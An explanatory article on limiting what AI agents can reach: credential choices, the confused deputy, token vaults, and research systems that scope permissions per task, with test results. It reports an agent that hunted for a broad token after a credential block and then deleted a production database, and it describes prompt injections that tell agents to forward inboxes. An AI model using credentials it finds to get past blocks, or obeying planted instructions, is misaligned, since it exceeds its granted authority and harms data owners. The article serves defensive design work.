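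The same reasoning applies to messages. An agent that sends reminders to a project team can choose the wrong recipient. If its credential covers only the team, the mistake causes some confusion and calls for an apology. If the credential covers every customer, the agent can send all of them a private note that nobody can recall. Restricting the recipients prevents a leak to customers but doesn't limit the number of messages, so an agent that sends hundreds a day will still waste much of its colleagues' time with mistaken ones.

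A script can reach whatever the account it runs under can reach. Suppose an agent writes a script to delete temporary files and gets the folder wrong. If the script runs in an isolated copy of the project, it can destroy only that copy, but under a developer's own account it can destroy the developer's other work and anything on connected drives. Counting tool calls per day also understates how much an agent is doing, because a single call can start a script that deletes 50,000 files.

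### Where the estimate fails

The error rate is the least reliable number in the formula. A company can measure its own rate, but ruling out rare errors takes many trials. If an agent makes 3,000 changes without a mistake, and errors are assumed to be independent, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Trials on ordinary tasks also provide little evidence about unusual conditions, such as the credential mismatch that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

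An agent's error rate may also depend on its access. Jarmak cites one organization's account of a year of using agents internally, in which agents with overly narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information. Removing an agent's read access might therefore reduce the harm from each error but increase the number of errors. This is a reason to restrict write access more tightly than read access, except where the data are sensitive.

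An agent's errors also aren't random. It may avoid live stores because their names are clear, or target one repeatedly because a note is out of date. If it deletes the same store twice, the second deletion destroys no additional data, so the formula overstates the loss.

Errors are a bigger problem when they arrive together, because a company that could absorb small daily losses might fail after one large loss. Suppose the agent in the example makes no mistakes for nine days, then misreads a label on the tenth and damages 20 different stores. It still averages two errors and an expected loss of 20,900 dollars a day, but the company loses about 209,000 dollars in one day.

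Several agents can together exceed the risk a company accepts without any of them breaking a rule. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to spend up to $50,000 on an order, for a company willing to have $250,000 at risk. A price alert prompted them all to buy at about the same time. Every purchase was within its own limit, but the total at risk averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept. In another version, the alert also cut the share the company could recover from 75% to 25%. Even a shared limit on the agents' combined spending then failed in 59% of runs, because the risk of each purchase was still calculated using the usual 75% recovery rate.

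These results depend on settings that the researchers chose, but the test runs they analyzed give some support to the underlying worry. In those runs, the task largely determined which external effects occurred, and the individual agent mattered much less. Ten copies of an agent working from the same wrong instruction are closer to one large risk than to ten small ones.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that leaked data, downtime and reputational damage may not be measurable on the same scale as money, and suggest keeping separate totals. For a message sent to the wrong customers, a description of who would see it is probably more useful than an invented dollar figure.

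Hidden links between systems can make even a careful estimate wrong. A reviewer relying on system names might have made the same wrong guess about staging as the PocketOS agent. In the invented example, a 1% chance that the test store also holds live data would raise the average cost of an error with narrow access from $500 to $1,495 (0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $100,000). The worst case would rise from $500 to $100,000.

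## Choosing the identity and credentials an agent runs with

The account an agent runs under determines most of its reach before it receives a task. A company can let the agent act as one of its users, give it an account of its own, or let it act for a user through a limited grant. These options are easier to compare if we separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether they may do what they ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

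### Running as the user

An agent started on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's own account. It gets access to the developer's files and saved logins, and has the developer's permissions on every connected service, including permissions the developer has never used. Much the same happens when somebody pastes a personal password or token into an agent's settings.

When an agent uses a user's credential, the services it calls log its actions under the user's name. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a small security blog, describes an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. and appears in every log as an employee doing an ordinary export. Darinor is writing about an attack, but a mistake leaves the same record. An investigator can't tell from the log whether a person or a program made the error, or whether a program is still running and about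 to repeat it.

When an agent runs under an employee's account, its access is hard to revoke separately. Disabling the account stops the agent but also locks out the employee and breaks any script that uses the same login. Changing the password may not stop the agent, because on many services the tokens a user created earlier keep working. A separate token for the agent is better, since the employee can revoke only that token, but the agent's actions may still appear under the employee's name.

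*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticizes both shared credentials and agents that run under local user accounts. NIST accepts that many developers prefer to work locally, and suggests putting a local agent in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit the files and programs it can access.

### Giving the agent its own account

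An account that belongs to a program is often called a service account. An agent with a new service account has only the permissions an administrator grants it, not those of any employee. The logs show the agent's name, and disabling the account stops the agent without locking employees out of their own accounts. However, everyone who relies on the agent loses it, and disabling the account doesn't cancel any keys to other accounts that the agent has found.

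A separate account can still have far too many permissions. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team in a hurry that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with wide permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that violate company policy and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" some data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. No attacker was involved, and the account's permissions allowed every step. If older programs still use the account, the logs also don't show whether the agent or one of those programs acted.

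An agent that serves many people from one account may also need far more access than any single request requires. In a guide, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity, but notes that one agent may act for many users at once. Suppose ten employees each have 20 folders that none of the others can open. An agent that serves all ten from one account needs access to 200 folders, although any single request concerns at most 20.

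### The confused deputy

Suppose one of those employees, a project coordinator, asks the shared agent to move the March files to the archive. She means her own team's files, which are the only ones she can open. The agent also finds March folders belonging to the legal and payroll teams and moves those too. The file service checks the agent's account, which has access to every folder, and allows each move. If the coordinator had tried to move the other teams' folders herself, the service would have blocked her.

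Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. It occurs when a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The coordinator's request was reasonable and nobody meant any harm, but because she went through the agent, her own account's permissions no longer limited the damage her mistakes could do.

Surapani and colleagues explain that agents bring the problem back because the person who asks, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be separate. If the service can check only the credential, it can't detect that the request came from somebody with narrower access. They therefore want permission for each tool call to depend on whose authority the agent is exercising and for what task, as well as on whether the credential is valid.

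Instructing the agent to check what the coordinator may open would make such errors rarer but not prevent them all. A more reliable approach is to send the file service the identities of both the agent and the coordinator, and have it allow only actions that both are permitted to take. For the coordinator's request, that would cut the agent's access from 200 folders to 20.

### Acting for a user through a limited grant

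OAuth, a widely used standard, is the usual way to give an application access to a user's account on another service. The application sends the user to the service's own login page, so it never handles the password. There the user signs in and sees which permissions the application is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues the application a token for those permissions.

The agent can get only the part of the user's access that the user approves. This can still be too much, because an application may request all of it and a busy user may agree. NIST warns that moving to a modern authorization system doesn't by itself fix overly broad access.

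OAuth doesn't guarantee a clear log either. Darinor's 2 a.m. export used an ordinary OAuth token, and the log listed only the employee. An extension called token exchange, a published standard since January 2020, lets one token identify both the person who delegated the work and the agent doing it. If each service along the way reads and records both identities, the logs can show that the agent moved the files on the coordinator's behalf. Darinor writes that most agent software doesn't use the extension, though this is one blogger's impression.

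The coordinator can revoke a grant without affecting her own login or anyone else's use of the agent. The revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If she revokes the grant when a token has 40 minutes left, the token could keep working for those 40 minutes.

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, revoking an agent's credentials mainly prevents further mistakes. It can stop an agent stuck in a loop, but the PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to revoke its token.

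Delegation suits work that a particular person requests. A nightly cleanup job has no requester, so the agent needs its own account with narrow permissions and a named employee responsible for it. Delegation also works less well if the agent holds several users' tokens, because it could pick the wrong one. The software around the agent should choose the token based on who made the request.

### NIST's guidance so far

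NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Each of the agent's tokens should be narrow in scope and valid only for the service it is meant for. NIST also observes that teams often don't give short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials. It considers existing standards good enough to start with, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

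This advice is not a finished guide for agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to build and document example systems. It asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a talk on 10 November. The note still described the project as planned.

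NIST has moved faster on tokens in general. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how systems issue, verify and revoke tokens. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post. A company choosing credentials now therefore has general principles to follow but must work out the details for its own agents.

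### Operations, resources, environment and lifetime

Whoever creates a credential should decide which operations it allows, which resources it covers, whether it works in staging or production, and how long it lasts. For an agent that attaches new web addresses to a test version of a website, the ideal credential would only let it add and remove addresses for that website in staging, and would expire when the job is finished. Many services can't issue a credential that precise.

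Abdelwahab lists four levels of access to Railway's API:

- An account token reaches everything in the account, across every workspace the user belongs to.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace. Railway recommends it for a team's automated testing and deployment.
- A project token reaches one project, and its creator can restrict it to one environment.
- OAuth is for outside applications that act for a user, with specific permissions that the user has granted.

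Of the four, only OAuth seems to limit which actions the holder can take as well as where it can take them. A project token restricted to staging would confine the web-address agent to that project's staging environment, but the agent could probably still delete the project's test disks. That risk is much smaller than the risk from an account token, and many teams would find it acceptable.

PocketOS's token was an account token, and Abdelwahab admits that the easiest path "produced a token with more access than the work required". Defaults matter on other platforms too, because people rarely narrow broad ones, as the GitHub workflow files showed. An administrator should therefore check how much access the easiest path grants before letting staff create credentials for agents.

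Restricting access to an environment may not prevent changes to it. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which hides its settings, logs and stored variables from other members. Those members can still trigger a deployment by submitting code, so an agent with an ordinary member's access could change a restricted production system even though it couldn't open the system's settings.

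Giving credentials a short lifetime mostly protects against those that people forget. If PocketOS's token had expired after the web addresses were set up, it would have been useless when the agent found it. Expiry does much less to limit mistakes during the job. An agent making one request per second can make 3,600 requests before a one-hour token expires.

Railway also lets agents connect without a stored token. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The agent then gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. It can still use a permitted tool on the wrong one of the chosen projects, and if an old account token is still in a file on the same machine, the agent may be able to use that instead. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

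### A broad key in a readable file

A narrow credential does little to limit what an agent can do if the agent can also read a file containing a broad one. For example, if a script on the same machine contains an account token, a narrow staging token limits the agent only until it uses the account token.

Narrowing an agent's official credential may make a forgotten key more dangerous. An agent with less access is refused more often, and the PocketOS agent went looking for a token after a credential problem blocked its work. NIST similarly warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access.

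Such keys are common, and NIST says people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024. Of the 69.6 million public repositories GitGuardian scanned, about 3.2 million (4.61%) contained at least one secret. Kenney and colleagues note that this is a vendor's measurement and that finding a key doesn't prove it still worked.

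Deleting the file that holds a key with broad permissions is only a partial fix, because copies may remain in the repository's history, a backup or an old chat. The owner should cancel the key at the service that issued it. If other programs still need the key, the agent can run in a container or under a separate operating-system account that can't read it. Jarmak used a similar boundary in a benchmark, where a different operating-system account owned the repositories, so the system blocked the agent's attempts to write to them regardless of its prompt.

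NIST also recommends tokens that work only with a private cryptographic key held by the intended user. It presents them as a defence against theft, but they should also stop an agent from using a token it comes across. They fail if somebody has saved the key in the same folder as the token.

### Letting a trusted service attach the secret

A more thorough approach is to keep secrets out of the agent's environment altogether. The agent writes a request without a key and names the connection to use, such as "GitHub". A trusted service outside that environment looks up the key, attaches it if the request is going to the right address, and sends the request on. The agent gets the reply without seeing the key.

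Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic, tested a commercial version of this design, the company's Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They wrote down the expected result of each check in a fixed set, then ran the checks from inside the isolated environment where the product runs agents' code. One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other a connection to FRED, a source of economic data.

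The researchers searched for the key from inside the agent's environment and did not find it in the 20 environment variables, in 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, or in the request as it appeared before leaving the agent's side. They also tried the two addresses from which programs on rented servers can often fetch cloud credentials, and neither responded.

Other checks tested whether the vault sent the key to the wrong outside services. The researchers sent requests to three public services that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the key. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it carried no credentials, so the vault hadn't attached the GitHub key to it. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the vault had attached a working key. All 16 security checks gave the expected result.

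The FRED connection, however, didn't work. The vault was configured to send the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned an error that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure because no secret leaked. The failure also weakens the FRED half of the experiment a little, because without a successful request to compare against, it is harder to tell whether the vault kept that key from other sites or never attached it anywhere.

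The evaluation is a reasonable check that the product did its basic job that day. Sixteen checks are too few to establish a failure rate, and the researchers didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request. Their search could also have missed a key in an unfamiliar format. No language model helped choose the checks, so the results don't show whether agents make fewer damaging mistakes when they use a vault.

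A vault probably prevents only some of those mistakes. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the second clearly fell less because hiding a key doesn't reduce what the key can do.

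At PocketOS, a vault could have kept the token out of the file where the agent found it. But if PocketOS had given the agent a connection to Railway that used the same account token, the agent could have sent the same deletion request, and the vault would have attached the token. The vault would then have been a confused deputy itself, using its broad authority for an agent whose task needed very little.

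The trusted service therefore also needs to check what each request does. Kenney and colleagues recommend fixed rules on things like the destination, the type of request and the user's entitlements. For some services, checking the destination isn't enough. The PocketOS deletion went to a general address for Railway's API, and only the text inside the request identified it as a deletion. Jarmak suggests putting a service with a fixed set of operations in front of platforms like Railway. For the web-address agent, that service could offer only "add address" and "remove address".

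### Testing what must fail and what must work

The two-way check that Jarmak recommends for an agent's written record also works for a single credential: every forbidden operation must fail and every needed one must succeed. For the web-address agent, the tests might look like this:

| Request made with the agent's credential | Choice it tests | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a test address in staging, then remove it | Needed work | Succeeds |
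| Delete a throwaway disk in staging | Operations | Refused |
| Add an address to a different project | Resources | Refused |
| Add an address in production | Environment | Refused |
| Add an address in staging after the expiry time | Lifetime | Refused |

The tester should send these requests directly instead of asking the agent to try them. If the agent declines to delete the disk, that shows only how the model behaved on one occasion, and the credential may still allow the deletion. The refusal has to come from the service that controls the disk. A Railway project token would probably fail this test, for the reason given above, and the company would have to accept the risk or put a service with narrower permissions between the agent and Railway.

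Both kinds of test are necessary because an agent that can add an address may also be able to delete everything else, while one that can't delete anything may be unable to do its job. A credential that has stopped working, for example, would pass every test that requires a refusal. Kenney and colleagues included the successful GitHub request for the same reason, since an environment with no network connection would also have leaked no keys.

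The tests in the table cover one credential, so the tester also needs to look for others. Using the searches in the Corvic evaluation as a model, the tester can work from inside the agent's environment to check variables, common credential files and the addresses that serve cloud credentials, then retry the forbidden requests with any credentials found. Jarmak would also test whether any credential the agent can reach can destroy both the live data and its backups. If one can, she would separate that authority before working on the agent's prompts.

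The tester should repeat these tests after every change. Running them on a schedule also makes sense, because the provider may change a role or scope without the company noticing.

### Signs that scope has drifted

Access tends to grow in small steps, each with a sensible reason at the time. Several signs suggest that an agent's credential no longer matches its job:

- A request that the service used to refuse now succeeds.
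- The credential covers all projects or repositories, and the company has added new ones since the last review. The agent's reach has grown even though nobody changed its permissions.
- A permission that somebody added for one job still works after the job has ended.
- The agent hasn't used a permission for months. This is weaker evidence, because an agent may need some permissions only in an emergency.
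- The logs show the agent using a credential that isn't in its written record, or acting for a user who didn't ask for anything.
- Another agent or script has started using the same credential.
- The person responsible for the agent has left, or can't explain why it needs a particular permission.

A sudden rise in refused requests is also worth investigating, because the provider may have tightened a scope or the agent may have started attempting work outside its job. The safer response is to find out which request failed, add only the permission it needs if the request belongs to the agent's job, and run the tests again. Giving the agent a broader role would stop the refusals faster, but an administrator in a hurry may choose the broadest one available.

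## Narrowing permissions to each task and widening them when needed

An agent that only attaches web addresses can keep using the same narrow credential. A general assistant gets a different job each time, so any fixed set of permissions that covers all its jobs will allow more than any one of them needs.

Suppose an assistant handles somebody's email. It needs to read messages to summarize them, read and send to answer them, and read and delete to clear out old newsletters. No single job needs all three permissions, but a fixed set has to include them all, so the assistant can delete mail while writing a summary. Every job added to its role makes this worse. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically set agents up this way, with every tool the role might need available during every task.

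The alternative is to grant permissions for one task and withdraw them afterwards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, supports limiting permissions to the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. Practice seems to lag behind this advice. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, nine described controlling which data and tools their agents could reach, and eight described limiting the tools or their use, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

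### Five places to narrow one email task

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can narrow an agent's scope: the tools the agent sees, the individual call, the call's arguments, the data that comes back, and the work the agent hands to other agents. The simple request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it," a test task from Iyer and Babu's *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), shows how these levels differ.

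The task needs tools for searching, reading, drafting and sending. If the software around the agent hides all other tools, the agent can't pick the delete tool by mistake. But the underlying credential may still allow deletion, as with the GitHub assistant.

Software can also check each call as the agent makes it. It could allow one send after a draft exists and refuse a second, so an agent stuck in a loop couldn't email Dana 500 times. Many systems don't do this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. These frameworks restrict which tools an agent has, but they don't authorize each call by default.

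The arguments are the details of a call, such as the recipient and the text. A rule can require that the message go to Dana's address and belong to the budget thread. Without that rule, the agent could choose another Dana or reply to everyone on the thread. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that OAuth scopes cover a kind of operation, such as sending, but don't specify the recipient or content that a task implies.

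The software can also trim the data that comes back. If a search returns only the budget thread, the agent can't paste a line from somebody's salary review into the reply.

Finally, the agent may ask a helper agent to check the figures in a spreadsheet. The helper needs to read that one file, but not the mailbox. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design in which the software limits permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files, and no helper's permissions can exceed that limit. The main agent proposes the helper's permissions in the same decision that hands over the work, so if it misunderstands the subtask, it may also request the wrong permissions.

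Some mistakes pass all five levels. For example, the agent might use the right tool to reply to the right Dana, but copy in last year's total by mistake.

### Writing rules for each request

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and an ordinary program enforces them. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week".

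1. The model reads the request and writes a rule that allows one thing, a search for that email. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.
2. The search finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading recent mail, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack. These allow calls that the old rules did not, so they need approval.
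3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes restricting messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent refuses the call and gives the agent the reason. The agent goes on to post the summary.

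The trick in the last step is called indirect prompt injection, and most tests of these systems use it.

Progent tells steps 2 and 3 apart with a logic solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows any call that another doesn't. New rules count as a narrowing only if the old rules already allowed every call they allow. Swapping one permitted recipient for another is therefore an expansion, even though the number of recipients stays the same. This helps against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, because an agent that switches to a different person named Dana halfway through would need approval.

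Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work and plants attackers' instructions in the data. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the system approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion.

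Only 6% of the rule updates were expansions, so a task with ten updates would produce 0.6 approval requests on average. The researchers had allowed non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, which probably kept requests down. For the same reason, we can learn little from the AgentDojo results about what happens when an agent can't read something it needs.

Progent guarantees that its rules are enforced, but not that they are good rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that writing rules by hand is error-prone. Having a model write them saves work, but the model can also make mistakes. If it takes "Dana" to mean Dana in sales when the user meant Dana in finance, Progent will enforce a rule that permits the wrong person.

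### Computing the smallest grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on a model's judgment about permissions. It starts from the OAuth scopes that services already publish, each of which allows a fixed list of operations. The system arranges these scopes into a hierarchy, placing scope A below scope B if B allows everything A allows.

When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it expects to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call:

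minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one suitable scope for each call

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. Permissions the user has already granted stay in place, so the calculation finds only the missing scopes. MiniScope asks the user for these, and the user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse. MiniScope keeps the real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls within the granted scopes.

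Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately would be simpler but can grant more permissions than necessary. Suppose a task needs two operations. One scope covers the first and allows 5 operations, another covers the second and allows 5, and a third covers both and allows 8. Choosing call by call allows 10 operations in total, while the third scope alone allows 8. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can run under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

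Counting operations is a crude measure of danger. A scope with two operations that delete mail scores lower than one with ten that read it. Zhu and colleagues allow for other scoring rules but don't settle which is best. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes a related difficulty. A task can have two minimal sets of permissions, neither broader than the other. One might expose the user's contacts and the other their calendar. A formula can choose between them, but only the owner knows which exposure matters more.

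Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's choices with those of language models asked to find the smallest sufficient scopes. A language model wrote the test requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Three leading commercial models of 2025 found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' wrong answers were too broad, but some were too narrow to do the job. In Outlook, for instance, Mail.ReadWrite sounds as if it includes everything in Mail.Read, but it doesn't. An administrator going by the names could easily make the same mistake.

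Zhu and colleagues also checked ChatGPT's and Claude's ready-made connections to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 operations, but its tools needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the connection was advertised as only reading it. The requested permissions are worth checking before anyone clicks "agree", because a list of tools that looks narrow may come with much broader access.

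MiniScope added 1–6% to running time, but the burden on users was larger. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At 20 requests a day, that is roughly 4 to 12 interruptions. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary tasks run as before because their calls stay within the permissions granted, but they report no task-success rate.

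The scopes also limit how precise MiniScope can be. Once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, it can send the reply to the wrong Dana. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because asking about every recipient might lead people to approve everything without reading it.

### Changing the tools at every step

An agent granted permissions for a whole task can still use its send tool during steps that only require reading. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the agent's tools at each step.

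Before an agent is deployed, AgenTRIM lists the agent's tools by examining the code, then runs each one to see what it does. It labels read-only tools low-risk and tools that change something outside the agent high-risk. During a task, the agent first proposes its next calls. If they are all low-risk, the agent gets every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If it proposes both kinds in one step, such as reading a message and sending a reply, AgenTRIM allows the reading and defers the sending.

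A second language model then evaluates each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the request and the progress so far, but not the agent's reasoning, so a bad argument in that reasoning doesn't reach it directly. This model can still be wrong, which makes the check less predictable than Progent's or MiniScope's.

On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants containing attacks, an agent using AgenTRIM completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, and fewer attacks against it succeeded. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run. Betser and colleagues also report better results than several rivals, including Progent, but they took those figures from the rivals' papers, so differences in the models used could explain part of the gap.

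Two of the AgenTRIM experiments had no attacker. In one, a growing number of tools had incorrect descriptions. The ordinary agent completed fewer tasks as the errors accumulated, while AgenTRIM's results held steady because it had checked what the tools did. Out-of-date documentation is a realistic cause of accidents, but this experiment measured task completion, not damage.

The other experiment used 1,000 requests and three safety rules, each of which required a safety tool to run alongside a particular working tool. AgenTRIM broke none of the rules. An ordinary agent with the same safety tools also complied, but only about 15% of its safety calls were necessary. Without the safety tools, the ordinary agent broke the rules every time. AgenTRIM refused to run the working tools that depended on the missing safety tools, and its score for using working tools correctly fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

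Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, goes further by hiding a risky tool until certain facts are established. Each tool has a written contract that lists what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. For the reply to Dana, the send tool appears only after an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. The system looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score. The score is the number of steps plus the risk multiplied by a penalty λ, with a high-risk tool counting as 4.

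Setting λ too low causes refusals. At λ = 0.5, a one-step risky shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the system prefers it to a safe four-step route. The system then withholds the risky tool because nobody has authorized it, and the task fails. In the benchmark of 182 simulated tasks, half of those that needed authorization failed at this setting, and overall success was 89%. At λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9, the system takes the safe route, and every task succeeded. With seven real language models, gating used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than a version that ignored risk.

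The same tests recorded no successful attacks, but this follows almost directly from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that isn't available. The contracts matter more, because in the benchmark, reading an email can establish that deleting it is approved. An agent that opened the wrong email might therefore also be able to delete it.

### What attack tests reveal about accidents

Surapani and colleagues recommend judging these systems on wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delay, as well as on the attacks they block. The published results cover some of these measures more thoroughly than others.

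| System | Main test | Task success | Wrongful refusals | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | Attacks on AgentDojo and ASB | About unchanged | Counted within task success | Approval for 6% of rule updates |
| MiniScope | Generated requests for ten services | Not reported | Not reported | 1–6% more time; confirmation on 18–60% of simulated requests |
| AgenTRIM | Attacks on AgentDojo, plus tests without attackers | Better than the unprotected agent | Counted within task success | About 1.85 times the time and twice the cost |
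| Causal gating | 182 simulated tasks, plus attacks | 100% at λ = 2, 89% at λ = 0.5 | 0% or 50% of tasks needing authorization | About 17% more tokens |

None of these tests measures how much damage an agent's accidental mistakes cause. Progent, AgenTRIM and causal gating were built mainly to resist attacks, and their main results count successful attacks. MiniScope was also designed to handle unreliable models, but its tests measured how broad the granted permissions were and the overhead of enforcing them.

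Narrowing permissions probably protects less against accidents than against attacks. A planted instruction usually calls for an action the task doesn't need, such as forwarding an inbox during a summary, and narrowing removes the permission for that action. But many honest mistakes involve using the right tool on the wrong target. Iyer and Babu state that gating doesn't prevent wrong arguments to an authorized tool, or its misuse after authorization. Gating would not have helped the GitLab engineer, who was authorized to empty a database directory and emptied the wrong one.

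The PocketOS deletion looks more like the attacks, since no staging task called for deleting a production disk. Rules for each task could have stopped it if every request to Railway had been checked against them. How much a company benefits therefore depends on which kind of mistake its agents make, and nobody has a good count of each kind.

Even the attack results don't measure how much harm each attack does. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* argues that a successful attack that produces a faulty draft counts the same as one that deletes the files in a repository. It proposes a benchmark that measures blast radius, but still only under attack. A similar benchmark for ordinary errors would give agents ambiguous names, stale notes and misleading error messages, then record what the agents changed outside the task.

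### Permissions that stretch and return

Narrowing also means limiting how long a permission lasts. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission exists. An assistant may be correctly authorized to send Dana's reply but still be able to send mail an hour later, when it misreads a different request.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions that it always holds. The agent's owner sets an envelope, the most access the agent can obtain without a policy change. A ceiling forbids certain operations outright, such as deleting a repository, and certain combinations of access.

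Every permission above the agent's baseline is a lease that expires. A lease lasts at most 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, so their limits are 60 minutes, 20 minutes and just under 7 minutes. Leases draw on a budget that slowly refills, and if the budget reaches zero, the agent returns to its baseline. A separate service issues and withdraws the credentials, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

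The cost rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = 1/(1 − φ) × the sum of the weights of the leased permissions

Here φ is the share of the combination already present in the session. Parkinson and colleagues use a combination of three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending information out or changing things. An agent may have any two. With one part, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. A third would make φ equal to 1 and the multiplier infinite, so the system refuses the request.

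| Parts of the combination present | Multiplier | Reading, per minute | Writing, per minute | Administering, per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Three | Infinite | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent is leasing, so one new permission can raise the rate for the existing ones. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so leasing read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access gives the agent a way to change things, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

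The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units, and then requests write access. Repeated requests carry a surcharge that fades with time, and here it raises the weight of writing by about 22%. The rate becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent works at that rate for six minutes, which uses 84 units, and then gives up both leases. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had leased both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

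Most of that saving comes from releasing permissions early. An agent that took both permissions at the start and released them after the same 12 minutes would incur 144 units. Early release saves 96 units, and waiting to request write access saves another 51. A company could get much of the benefit by making credentials expire as soon as a task ends.

The budget offers little protection against a fast mistake. At 14 units a minute, a nine-second deletion uses about 2 of the 600 units in the example's budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent holds access, not how much harm it does. They would put irreversible operations under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

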